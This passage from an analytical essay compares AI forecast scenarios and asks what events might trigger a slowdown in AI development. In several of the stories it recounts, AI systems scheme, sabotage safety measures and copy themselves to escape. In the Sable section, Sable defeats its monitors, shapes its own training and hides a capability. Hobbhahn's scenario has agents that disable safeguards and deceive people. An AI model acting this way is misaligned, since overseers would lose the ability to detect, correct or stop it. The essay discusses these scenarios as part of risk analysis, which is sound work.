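These results persuade most people at the company that misuse is a bigger worry than misalignment. Anthropic first runs its new model, Claude Epic, under strict controls, then loosens some of them as the model behaves well and pressure grows to sell it at a competitive price. So the evidence changes the company's precautions but doesn't slow its development. Anthropic shares its safety findings with OpenAI and Google, but the State Department refuses its request to pass them to Chinese developers. Meanwhile the companies lose a source of future warnings, because more intensive training turns the models' written reasoning into a shorthand that people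 struggle to read. Researchers find a way to keep the reasoning readable, but their method makes the models perform worse.

Several readers commented on the passage about changing goals. One pointed out that models may soon be capable enough to recognise a test of whether they are faking obedience. A technique's success on such tests would then be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it detects no test. Another reader said L Rudolf L assumes at this point that the problem is solved, and much of the story depends on that assumption. If it is wrong, capable systems could be hiding their goals throughout the calm of the late 2020s. The people in the story who expect a sudden takeover make this argument, and years of good behaviour don't change their minds because they predicted good behaviour right up to the takeover.

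A clearer warning appears in 2027, when evaluations show that leading models, including some that anyone can download, could meaningfully help someone engineer a pandemic. Safety organisations and several government agencies put moderately effective safeguards on models that companies run on their own servers, but nobody finds a good way to contain the downloadable ones. Governments don't care enough to try harder because there has been no major incident. By 2030 anyone who looks can find a model that will design unnaturally lethal viruses. No attack follows, partly because laboratory work is hard and partly because, by luck, no capable terrorist tries. The trigger for a slowdown is absent even without a dispute over the evidence, because officials are waiting for a crisis.

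In late 2027, Anthropic's leaders tell senior American officials, including President Trump, that they have built AGI. To the officials this sounds like earlier product launches, and they can't see why the model is such a big deal. They heard the word "singularity" a year or so earlier, when AI learned to write software, and since 2025 most people haven't been able to tell whether one model is smarter than another. OpenAI and Google also describe AGI as a gradual boost to the economy. According to L Rudolf L, Google does so because it has no interest in what it regards as science fiction, and OpenAI because it wants any intelligence explosion to get as far as possible before the government steps in.

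The public objects to losing work. By 2028 an American political faction wants the law to require humans "in the loop" in many jobs, and the European Union passes a milder version of the proposal. Other politicians take over the protest group PauseAI and refocus it on fears about white-collar jobs. South Korea bans AI companions because of its falling birth rate. The European rules slow the spread of AI through European offices, where people are paid to approve decisions that AIs have already made. Between 2030 and 2033 many fully AI-run businesses move to less regulated places and serve their customers from there. The training of stronger models continues in the United States and China.

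One reader thought AI progress mysteriously slows down around 2030 in L Rudolf L's story. L Rudolf L replied that it doesn't. AIs keep making AIs more intelligent, though the need for expensive experiments slows them somewhat. But by then a lack of intelligence limits almost nothing else in the economy, so people stop noticing the improvement.

Another reader expected superintelligence less than a year after the point the story reaches in 2027 and 2028. The failed briefing matters more on that faster timeline, because any measure that needed more than a few months would have had to start almost as soon as the meeting ended. In L Rudolf L's version, officials who misunderstand the news in 2027 still have years to correct the mistake.

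### A limit that nobody chose in A Medium Scenario

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A Medium Scenario* in response to the AI 2027 team's call for alternative timelines. By "medium" they mean a future in which AI changes a great deal without becoming superintelligent. They give the companies joke names, such as ShutAI for the leading developer, and present the story as one plausible future rather than an exact prediction.

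Its alignment warning comes in the winter of 2026–27, when a law firm's AI agents have trouble reaching clients who need to authorise documents and forge their electronic signatures. Investigators read the agents' working notes and find that they knew this was illegal but figured nobody would care. Only AI safety researchers do. The incident lacks the ambiguity of Kokotajlo's honeypots, because nobody contrived the situation and the agents put their intention in writing. But it is small, and misbehaviour has by then become rarer and subtler than it was in 2025, so the forgery is easy to treat as a leftover problem.

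Most people notice unemployment instead, and the government does respond to that:

| Date | Reported unemployment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026–27 | 6% | A couple of states have job placement programmes, set up after protests the previous autumn |
| January 2028 | 10% | A $2,000 cheque for every adult, and three more cheques by mid-October |
| February 2029 | 15% | A universal basic income of $1,000 a month per adult |
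| End of 2029 | 25% | The payments continue |

None of these measures slows AI, and if anything they protect it, because people who can pay their rent have less reason to demand that the companies stop. The head of ShutAI sees this early and campaigns for a basic income in 2026, when he gives up nothing by supporting one. President Trump quietly turns down a plan to redistribute 20% of the AI and robotics companies' profits. The Democratic candidate, Josh Shapiro, wants the law to reserve many jobs for humans even if AI does the actual work, and he briefly considers nationalisation. He loses the 2028 election to J. D. Vance, whom ShutAI helps. On the company's social network, the most popular in the country, Vance's personalised advertisements work very well while Shapiro's fail for no clear reason. ShutAI ignores a court order to provide equal access.

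The election is a second version of Kokotajlo's worry that AI could weaken the governments meant to control it. In his essay the damage comes from a divided public, whereas here a single company controls what voters see and has friends in the White House. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues assume less than Kokotajlo, because their version only requires AI propaganda to shift some votes in one election, not to reshape a whole culture.

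Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues also mention no change of course after terrorists use AI in biological attacks and cyberattacks at some point before 2035. In their scenario, no bioweapon kills more than a handful of people, and the worst blackout lasts two days across an area the size of Nevada.

The social network does slower damage. By the summer of 2027 teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than they did before it launched, and 22% of those aged 14 to 17 report having no close human friends. By 2035 women have about 0.1 children each on average. Parents notice the change and plead with their children to go outside. But the harm grows a little every month and most users enjoy themselves, so at no point would a government feel it had to act.

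AI progress slows in this story, although nobody decides to slow it for safety. Developers made quick gains in 2024 by training models to reason step by step, but these gains run out. In the spring of 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models inside the companies, and extra computing power barely helps. Tariffs, imposed as a trade measure and not out of alarm about AI, also contribute a little. The authors assume a 32% tariff on processors that make up 41% of the cost of a data centre, which raises the total by 0.32 × 0.41, or about 13%.

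Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues admit that humanity survives in this scenario by extraordinary luck, or perhaps because no other outcome was ever possible. If the agents' successors had kept getting smarter, the forged signatures would have been a serious warning, and people who ignored them would have had no second chance. Nobody solves alignment, so the happy outcome depends entirely on the ceiling on intelligence, which is plausible but far from certain according to the page's discussion of the scenario.

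### What forward-written forecasts can show

These forecasts give explanations that can be checked later. In 2021 Kokotajlo gave a specific reason why governments would be stuck, and in 2026 he and Collier could see that this reason had mostly proved wrong, while the tests had happened much as he described. If he had written only that governments would respond too slowly, he would have learned nothing. He regards such stories as a complement to forecasts with dates and probabilities, because writing out every step sometimes shows that an absurd-sounding idea is coherent or that a familiar one isn't.

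His record is much better on technology than on society, though. He foresaw agents but misjudged propaganda, and he expected new chip factories too soon. Whether a finding triggers a slowdown depends on how officials, voters and executives react to it, and he has been less accurate about that kind of reaction.

The three forecasts are also not independent evidence that inaction is likely, because their writers had all absorbed many of the same arguments about AI. Readers received L Rudolf L's scenario as a successor to Kokotajlo's essay, and Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues wrote theirs for Kokotajlo's project.

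Endings are another weak point, because they rest on the largest number of guesses. Kokotajlo stopped before writing his. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, written in three Sundays as a central guess about the future, calls its own endings "particularly open ended and weak". By the end of a scenario, people would also have the strongest evidence and the least time to decide.

There is a further problem with the method, and it bears directly on triggers. Suppose that every year there is a 15% chance of some event that persuades governments or companies to slow down. An author who chooses the likeliest course for each year will write "no slowdown" every time, because 85% beats 15%. After five years the story contains no trigger, yet the chance of at least one in that time is

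**1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%**

An event with a 15% chance of happening each year has about a 93% chance of happening at least once in the sixteen years from 2025 to 2040. The 15% is invented, and real years aren't independent, but a story made of likely steps will tend to leave out any event that is unlikely in each year and likely in the long run. An author can correct for this by drawing some events at random, or by splitting the story at an uncertain decision, as *AI 2027* does at the committee's vote. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) and the two later scenarios each follow a single path, so the lack of a deliberate slowdown in them is weak evidence that nobody will choose one.

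## Stories written to show how control is lost

Kokotajlo stopped his 2021 forecast before he had found an ending. Someone writing a cautionary story starts with the ending, in which people lose control of AI, and works out how it could happen. Whenever a character could have stopped the AI, the writer has to explain why nobody did.

### Doubts that nobody acts on

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, describes a takeover that begins in early 2025 and takes about two years. In his story, the company that builds the AI is the first institution to fail.

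The company starts with models that can operate a computer. It then develops a far more powerful successor, U3, through loops of self-improvement, and U3 rapidly automates the company's research and development. At this stage, people doubt that U3 is aligned and can't make sense of its internal thoughts.

U3's makers largely ignore both problems because rival companies and countries are not waiting. Neither problem proves that U3 is dangerous, since a harmless system could be just as hard to read. A worried researcher who can't read U3's thoughts can conclude only that nobody knows what it is planning. The downside of stopping is much easier to explain, because any executive can name the competitor who would take the lead. U3 also behaves cooperatively while it secretly develops unintended goals, so the doubters look a little more mistaken with each week of good work.

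Waiting for better evidence doesn't help the company, because once U3 becomes superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's computers and sabotages the safety measures, including the tools that might have confirmed the early doubts. The company had refused to slow down because it feared its rivals, but U3 copies itself to rival nations and to independent rogue networks.

The time between the first concern and the loss of control must be well under two years, because the concern arises only after U3 exists and people lose control before the story's final disasters. If, for illustration, building U3 took eight months and the disasters filled the last eight, that would leave eight months in between. A licensing law that took fourteen months to pass and enforce would come too late, but managers could order their staff to stop running U3 within a day. The timing condition therefore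 fails because no decision is ever made. Nobody with authority treats the doubts as a reason to decide anything, so the trigger for a slowdown is absent.

People notice the war and diseases that follow, but they don't learn in time that U3 caused them. U3 fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers. A government that believes a foreign power has attacked it has no reason to blame an AI company, and probably wants more help from one. U3 then releases engineered diseases, including some based on mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules), and society collapses worldwide. U3 prepares hidden industrial bases, recruits human collaborators, outpaces the remaining governments, and confines the few survivors to places it manages.

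### The alarm that fails in the Sable story

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a story about an AI called Sable. Galvanic, the company that builds Sable, is more careful than the one in Clymer's story. It has half a dozen tricks for keeping an AI from escaping, all validated on earlier models, according to the page-by-page comparison in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

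Sable differs from those earlier models. It has a long-term memory, it performs better the more machines it runs on, and it mostly reasons in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 processors and gives it difficult mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. At a hundred strings a second on each processor, sixteen hours of this comes to

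**100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion strings**

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person would need about fourteen thousand years to read that much, even if each string meant no more than one English word. Galvanic therefore has to rely on automatic monitors, which look for the patterns that earlier models showed when they reasoned about escape. An hour into the run, Sable is thinking in a different way, and the monitors can no longer detect reasoning about escape.

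By then Sable has learned enough to see that it could accomplish more without Galvanic's constraints. It knows that the engineers will train it the next day on whatever reasoning led to correct answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving a few problems. The training then builds those thoughts into every later copy. Sable could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention.

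SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, gives the intervals between the later stages:

| Approximate time after the run | What Sable does | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Next morning | Its planted thoughts enter the model through training | Good results in mathematics |
| A few days or more | Companies begin using it, and it steals a copy of itself from Galvanic | Nothing |
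| Over two months | Copies of a smaller version, Sable-mini, gather money, contacts and robots | Scams and odd events with no obvious common cause |
| Over five months | It sabotages rival AI projects, then has a dangerous virus made | Failed training runs and scandals, then an outbreak |
| About a year | It designs personalised cancer treatments | A tenth of humanity has died |
| Three years | It learns how its own mind works and makes itself superintelligent | Very little that they could still change |

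If the alarm had sounded after one hour, Galvanic would have had plenty of time to act. Fifteen hours of the run would have remained, the release was days away, and Galvanic could have switched off its own machines in minutes. People lose control in this story because the signal never appears, whereas in Clymer's story they carry on after it appears.

It is less certain that Galvanic would have stopped if the alarm had gone off. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a note on the book's companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies already scale up models that show plenty of warning signs. If they are right, a working alarm might have started an argument inside Galvanic much like the one about U3, and the engineers who wanted to stop would have needed to win it within days.

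The point of no return is harder to date than it looks. Sable is not superintelligent when it escapes, and it can't safely make itself so because retraining might change its goals. For months it depends on human workers and on data centres that people could shut down. Someone who discovered the theft in the first week might have had about five months before the outbreak. The later people find out, the more copies they have to deal with, and Sable-mini is soon in use worldwide.

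When a virus causes the worst crisis in the story, the evidence points away from AI. Police arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested a virus that would cure several diseases, but the logs show that his open-source model repeatedly warned him against the plan. The virus feels like a cold, then causes up to twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. Humanity responds by devoting every available processor to Sable-mini, which needs an hour to propose a cure for each patient. The deaths leave so many jobs empty that resistance to automation disappears. The crisis speeds up the spread of AI, and nothing triggers a slowdown before the story ends.

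Some of the story's details matter less than they seem to. In a video version, Sable reasons in ordinary text, as many separate copies, to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough. But that change makes the missed warning harder to explain. A person couldn't read a trillion words, but another AI could search them for plans to escape, so the story would have to explain why the company didn't look or didn't understand what it found.

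### The week that Gwern Branwen imagined

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a forerunner of both stories, in which an AI takes over in about a week. An earlier AI incident has already led to a rule that large training runs need a month's notice and approval from an ethics board. A researcher at a fictional company keeps his run below the threshold, partly because the paperwork would make him miss a deadline. At three in the morning, the model's understanding suddenly leaps. Nobody is watching the logs, where the leap would have looked like an ordinary bump. The model escapes onto the internet through a badly written website. On Monday, a carefully controlled government AI notices the anomalies and tells its overseers to push the red button. The managers who read this lack the authority to push it but can check for a false alarm, so they run the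 analysis again. Drones destroy the government AI before it finishes. A few people understand the situation on Wednesday, and on Thursday they start shutting down parts of the internet. This crisis-driven change of course comes too late. The shutdown mainly stops companies that obey the law, causes a global recession, and leaves most of the AI's network running.

### Why no incident is big enough in Catastrophe through Chaos

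Those three stories each have a single AI as the villain and an identifiable night when things went wrong. The disaster in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) has neither. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe. It is not what he expects overall, and he thinks AI could plausibly go very well.

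Hobbhahn assumes that by 2027 an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. Getting from there to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, and at least three companies are within six months of each other. Developers can make their systems behave well enough to be enormously useful, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence.

This scenario contains many warnings. AI agents regularly try to switch off the safeguards that slow them down, and they deceive their users and developers. Some accidents cost money and others kill people. When asked why they still use such systems, developers reply, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding."

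Hobbhahn accepts that the developers are right in a narrow sense. Suppose one system produces $100 billion in benefits and $5 billion in damage, and its successor produces $200 billion in benefits and $15 billion in damage. Each is worth keeping if one counts only what it has done so far. But the critics fear a later, more capable system, and these figures don't include the damage it could do. A government that waited until existing AI did more harm than good might not act before the catastrophe.

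At least in the slower versions, people have time to act. Three years would be enough for most measures a government could take on its own. But no failure seems serious enough to justify a drastic decision, so no one starts to make one. The public dislikes AI, but mainly because of jobs, and that anger creates little pressure to address catastrophic risks. The American government has no last-resort plan that the president could use to stop the race. The companies and the military share control of AI awkwardly, and neither is sure who is responsible for what.

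Everybody involved knows the stakes are high, but each blames someone else for not stopping. A company executive blames a foreign rival, and an official says the military wouldn't have allowed it. Then several dangers grow at once, including war, a man-made pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or country, and an AI that nobody controls. Hobbhahn doesn't predict which one ends in catastrophe. He finds this unsatisfying because he can't pick one event and work backwards to the best way of preventing it.

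One reader answered with a story in which people do act. Cheap robots cause mass unemployment, and a country bans automation because its citizens want their jobs back. The jobs don't return, because countries that still automate win its export markets and take over its research. The ban is on automation, and superintelligence is still a decade away, so this isn't quite a slowdown in AI development. But it helps explain why the executives and officials in Hobbhahn's story are reluctant to be the first to act.

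### A change of course that makes things worse

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post by Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, looks back from a future in which AI has turned out badly. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well. If it doesn't, he expects a "hot mess" with no single cause. Like Hobbhahn, he compares this to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had meant to become a four-year global conflict.

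In his rough outline of one such future, people blame AI for job losses, rightly or wrongly, and their hostility slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and blocks the general release of all new models.

The attack is a warning shot that people connect with AI, and the government acts on it. By the definitions in this comparison, the attack is a slowdown trigger and the scenario is crisis-driven. But the government restricts only who may use new models. AI companies keep developing them for their own research and for national security, and the public hears rumours about how powerful the models have become. One or two internal models act in the outside world without permission. China stops sharing its models and starts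 its own secret programme. In the end, one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

The least convincing step in the outline is the one from the attack to a ban on all public releases. A government that also wanted economic growth might restrict only models that could help with a similar attack, and Barak himself argues for narrow restrictions of this kind. The unauthorised actions are easier to believe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the month the essay appeared, though during a test.

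The restrictions also affect who sees the next warning. Barak argues that a model can fail silently inside a closed laboratory, while a public model has millions of users who might notice. Once new models are secret, the people best placed to notice a problem also have the strongest reasons to keep going. However, wide release gives terrorists more models to try. Barak would answer that companies can monitor requests, since someone planning an attack may not mind a refusal but will fear that the company has noticed the request.

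Barak is also wary of pauses, though he thinks governments should keep a verified pause among their options. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. Developers could also work right up to whatever limit the rules set. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, or to spot training disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. Barak works for a company that a pause would restrict, but supporters of a pause would also have to solve these practical problems. The reason for pausing he finds most convincing is that alignment research could catch up.

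### The objection that the ending decides everything

An author who has already decided that humanity loses can't include a warning that works. If Galvanic's alarm had sounded and the engineers had stopped the run, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had no catastrophe to describe. A cautionary story would therefore have no event that triggers a timely slowdown, whether the real chance of one was 5% or 95%, so readers can't use its ending to estimate that chance.

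This objection applies less to Hobbhahn and Barak, who say they are assuming a bad outcome and asking what would most likely have caused it. Someone can accept both of their answers and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

The usual defence is that a story tests whether each missed chance is believable. If the plot only works when an engineer is absurdly careless, the reader learns that ordinary care might have been enough. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they gave the company real precautions so that the AI's success wouldn't seem to come only from their own cynicism about AI companies. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they also slowed the story down because a direct leap to superintelligence, though in their view entirely plausible, would have felt less so to readers.

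Galvanic's carefulness makes the story more convincing, but Sable's sudden leap does not. A review on the website Prometheus Root describes the technique that lets Sable think across so many machines as a plot device, included to produce the necessary jump. The reviewer thinks it is at least as plausible that people would gradually hand the economy to AI because it is useful. Barak similarly finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story, because the danger in *AI 2027* grows through a chain of models inside believable institutions. He also expects people to see some warning signs if they are on that path.

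Barak's reason is that existing models misbehave in what he calls a bounded way. A model may misread a task, cheat at it or break rules to finish it, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that is true, people can use one AI to monitor another without fearing that the two will conspire. Barak grants that this may change as models improve. To address the objection that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice, he wants developers to monitor a model throughout its training, including the stages when it would still be bad at hiding.

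Barak also suggests thinking of misalignment as something that changes continuously while AI systems help to build their successors. He doubts that it would stay exactly level. In a simple version, each generation multiplies the misalignment of the last by a factor *r*:

**misalignment after n generations = starting misalignment × rⁿ**

With *r* at 1.2, misalignment grows to about six times its starting level after ten generations, while at 0.8 it falls to about a tenth. The starting level matters much less than whether *r* is above or below 1. Anyone designing a trigger therefore has reason to watch the trend from one model to the next rather than wait for a dramatic incident. Watching the trend works only if testers can measure misalignment that the model is trying to hide, and Sable hides its misalignment from the first night.

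A reader who wants to judge all the missed chances together has to decide how far they depend on one another. Galvanic and the wider world have at least five chances to catch Sable: the silent alarm, the theft of its weights, the replacement of Sable-mini, the sabotage of rival projects and the origin of the virus. Suppose people had an 80% chance of missing each one. If the chances were independent, the probability of missing all five would be

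**0.8⁵ ≈ 33%**

Sable's planted thoughts make every later copy conceal what it can do, so people who miss the first sign are more likely to miss the rest. If missing the first always meant missing the others, the probability of missing them all would be 80%. Critics who count many chances to stop Sable usually treat them as independent, and the disagreement depends partly on whether they are.

Yudkowsky and Soares can use this defence only in part, because they don't stand behind the individual steps. At the end of the story they say that its details are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program so strong that anyone can predict the result without predicting a single move. So showing that one of Sable's tricks would fail doesn't refute them. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable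 stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques of the book. The complaint in the essay's title is partly justified here, because people trust Stockfish to win after seeing it win many games, and there is no comparable record of superintelligent AI against humanity.

The prediction is also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity stands no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues in a competitive arms race. This leaves open the possibility of a slowdown, and the last part of their book asks what it would take to prevent such a disaster.

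The smallest change that would have saved people differs from story to story. The managers in Branwen's story needed permission to push the button on the first warning. At Galvanic, a rule that a run must stop whenever the monitors can no longer interpret the model's thoughts might have been enough. The company in Clymer's story had noticed that U3's thoughts were unreadable, so the same rule would have worked there only if its leaders had been willing to fall behind or their rivals had agreed to follow it too. In Hobbhahn's scenario, no single change is enough, because if one company stopped, at least two others would be close behind it.

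## National-security scenarios

In Hobbhahn's scenario, nobody is ready to stop all the companies at once. National-security writers instead expect the government to take charge when AI threatens the balance of power, usually after a shock such as a stolen model, a frightening cyberattack or a rival's sudden lead. Officials then take over AI projects at home or attack them abroad, which may speed up AI development.

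### What wakes Washington in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog's review of his forecasts, reports his account that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board. That June, his *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

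In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner describes how the government comes to take AGI seriously. He presents this as a forecast, though he also argues that no other arrangement would be sane. AI first becomes too big to ignore because, by 2025 or 2026, it earns technology companies more than $100 billion a year and solves problems better than people with doctorates. At some point there are terrifying demonstrations, perhaps of a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Officials may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks this discovery is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 it has one.

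Aschenbrenner bases his forecast of a sudden government response on his memory of early 2020. In late February the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects the response to AI to be just as late, crude and dramatic. However, he forecasts that governments will build more of the dangerous technology, whereas in 2020 they closed the places where the virus spread.

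The Manhattan Project itself is a slower precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent the president a warning that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. The government formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. Full-scale work began that December.

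In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, officials mainly fear that an enemy will get the weapon first, as officials did with the atomic bomb in 1941. They conclude from a model that could hack a power grid that AI will decide wars, though a government might instead respond to such a model by deciding to stop making them. The crisis changes the officials' course by giving them a reason to hurry.

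### What the government project does

Aschenbrenner thinks the AI companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation. In his scenario, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up in record time.

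In Aschenbrenner's scenario, whoever runs the government's AGI project has to build AGI fast, keep out spies, fend off Chinese attacks and prevent a rogue superintelligence from seizing control. Only the last task could require a slowdown. The government takes charge first, the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

A merged project could still make a slowdown easier to carry out. Aschenbrenner worries that private companies would race through the intelligence explosion, because a company that wanted to pause for safety would need its competitors to pause too. A single project needs only one decision, so deciding on a slowdown and putting it into effect could each take days instead of months. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year when the situation changes every week. But the project's leaders would have to want to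 stop, and the government would have appointed them out of fear of losing to China.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement without waiting for a shock. It says that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and it cites a formal recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. If the claim about China is right, the infiltration that Aschenbrenner expects officials to discover has already happened. So far the claim has not had the effect he expects from the discovery, perhaps because a general warning alarms officials less than catching a spy.

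### Spending part of the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner opposes a general pause but would accept a short delay by a country that is ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he writes that safety may well require slowing down at critical moments, for example by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A note in the essay's security chapter also mentions an extra six months, and *The Project* describes a dilemma over delaying one training run by three months. Another option is to shift a large fraction of the computing power from improving AI capabilities to alignment research.

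Ambiguous evidence would prompt such a delay. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner expects moments when the measurements look fine on the surface, a few warning signs suggest otherwise, and people mostly have no idea what is going on. He wants leaders to take approving each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as launching a military operation. He recommends the slowdown but doesn't predict it.

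Aschenbrenner thinks a slowdown could easily fail to happen. In one case he imagines, the warning sign is misbehaviour that researchers catch in a test. They adjust their procedure until the misbehaviour goes away, and automated AI researchers report that the alignment measurements look good. The humans don't fully trust these reports and have no scientific way to determine whether the fix will survive another hundredfold increase in scale, but they decide it will probably be fine. Meanwhile, China has stolen the model's weights and is right behind them. As with OpenBrain's patch in *AI 2027*, nobody knows whether the fix has corrected the underlying fault or only removed the warning sign.

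Whether the United States can afford a delay depends on how far ahead it is:

**remaining lead = lead at the start − length of the delay**

Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead, and expects a country only two months ahead to race almost without restraint. A six-month delay would leave the United States eighteen months ahead in the first case and four months behind in the second. Moving half of the computing power to alignment for six months would also shorten the lead, by three months if research speed were proportional to computing power.

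Six months is a large concession by Aschenbrenner's standards. At a decade of algorithmic progress per year, it amounts to five years' worth, and he thinks a lead of months could decide a war. The delay could also be pointless if China had stolen the weights, because China could keep developing the same model while the Americans paused, and everyone's safety would depend on how careful China was. He therefore treats security as a condition for safety.

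Aschenbrenner also suggests choosing red lines in advance, such as requiring that a model's written reasoning stay readable and reflect its actual thinking. But in later tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Applied strictly, the rule would already have required a stop. He offered it only as an illustration, and he knew of similar problems when he wrote. Still, if a company accepts a breach in a harmless model, it will find it harder to stop when a dangerous model breaks the same rule.

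Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could replace a lead in AI, because governments that fear superintelligence will also see that falling months behind might mean staying behind permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. A secret AI programme, by contrast, could gain a decisive advantage. He would offer China a deal only when it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and leave China's internal affairs alone. A deal made that late would do little to slow the race during the period he considers most dangerous.

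### How the forecast of government action stood in 2026

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. The technical forecasts did well, but the political ones did much worse. One technical forecast was that AI would master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a model generation or two. The best score Aschenbrenner cited was about 60%, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3%.

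| Expected by 2027 or 2028 | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading companies merge into a national project | No merger, and the companies still compete |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | No such funding |
| Democracies form an AI coalition | Separate deals between pairs of countries |
| The government restricts access to AI technology | Looser export controls, with Nvidia allowed to sell some advanced chips to China |
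| AI companies work closely with the military | Partly true: Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract, and Claude was the first model cleared for classified networks |

In November 2025, an executive order known as the Genesis Mission used the language of the Manhattan Project, but it directed national laboratories to use AI for science and left the companies independent. The review's political verdict is provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later. Even so, AI had become about as capable as Aschenbrenner expected without prompting the government response he expected, so capability alone looks like a weak trigger.

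Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was roughly the kind of demonstration he had described. On 4 October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in that position fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, but Clayton's duties are much smaller. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not operate as an AI research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend a role for the federal government. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

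According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force will review how companies report breaches and hacks, but its stated aim is to keep America in the lead. Nothing in its assignment requires anyone to slow down. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high."

Aschenbrenner could reply that the force resembles the uranium committee of 1939, which also did little at first. Full-scale work on the bomb began about two years after the committee formed. With the same delay from October 2026, a national AI project would start in late 2028, barely within his forecast and perhaps after the intelligence explosion had begun. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute before 2029, because any weak response can be counted as the project's early stage.

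*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the forecast helps bring about the dangerous world it describes, because people who hear that AI is a contest between nations are more likely to behave as if it were. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to humanity because appeals to national security won out over appeals to the security of everyone. Aschenbrenner seems to have changed how people talk about AI more than what the government does. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, but the United States was already restricting chip exports to China before he wrote, and the project he predicted doesn't exist.

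### Sabotage as a deterrent in Superintelligence Strategy

Aschenbrenner expects countries to have a strong incentive to attack each other's data centres, because a country that is falling behind has limited time to disable the leader's machines before the leader becomes unbeatable. He treats such attacks as a danger the American project must defend against. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, relies on the same danger to deter every country from trying to win.

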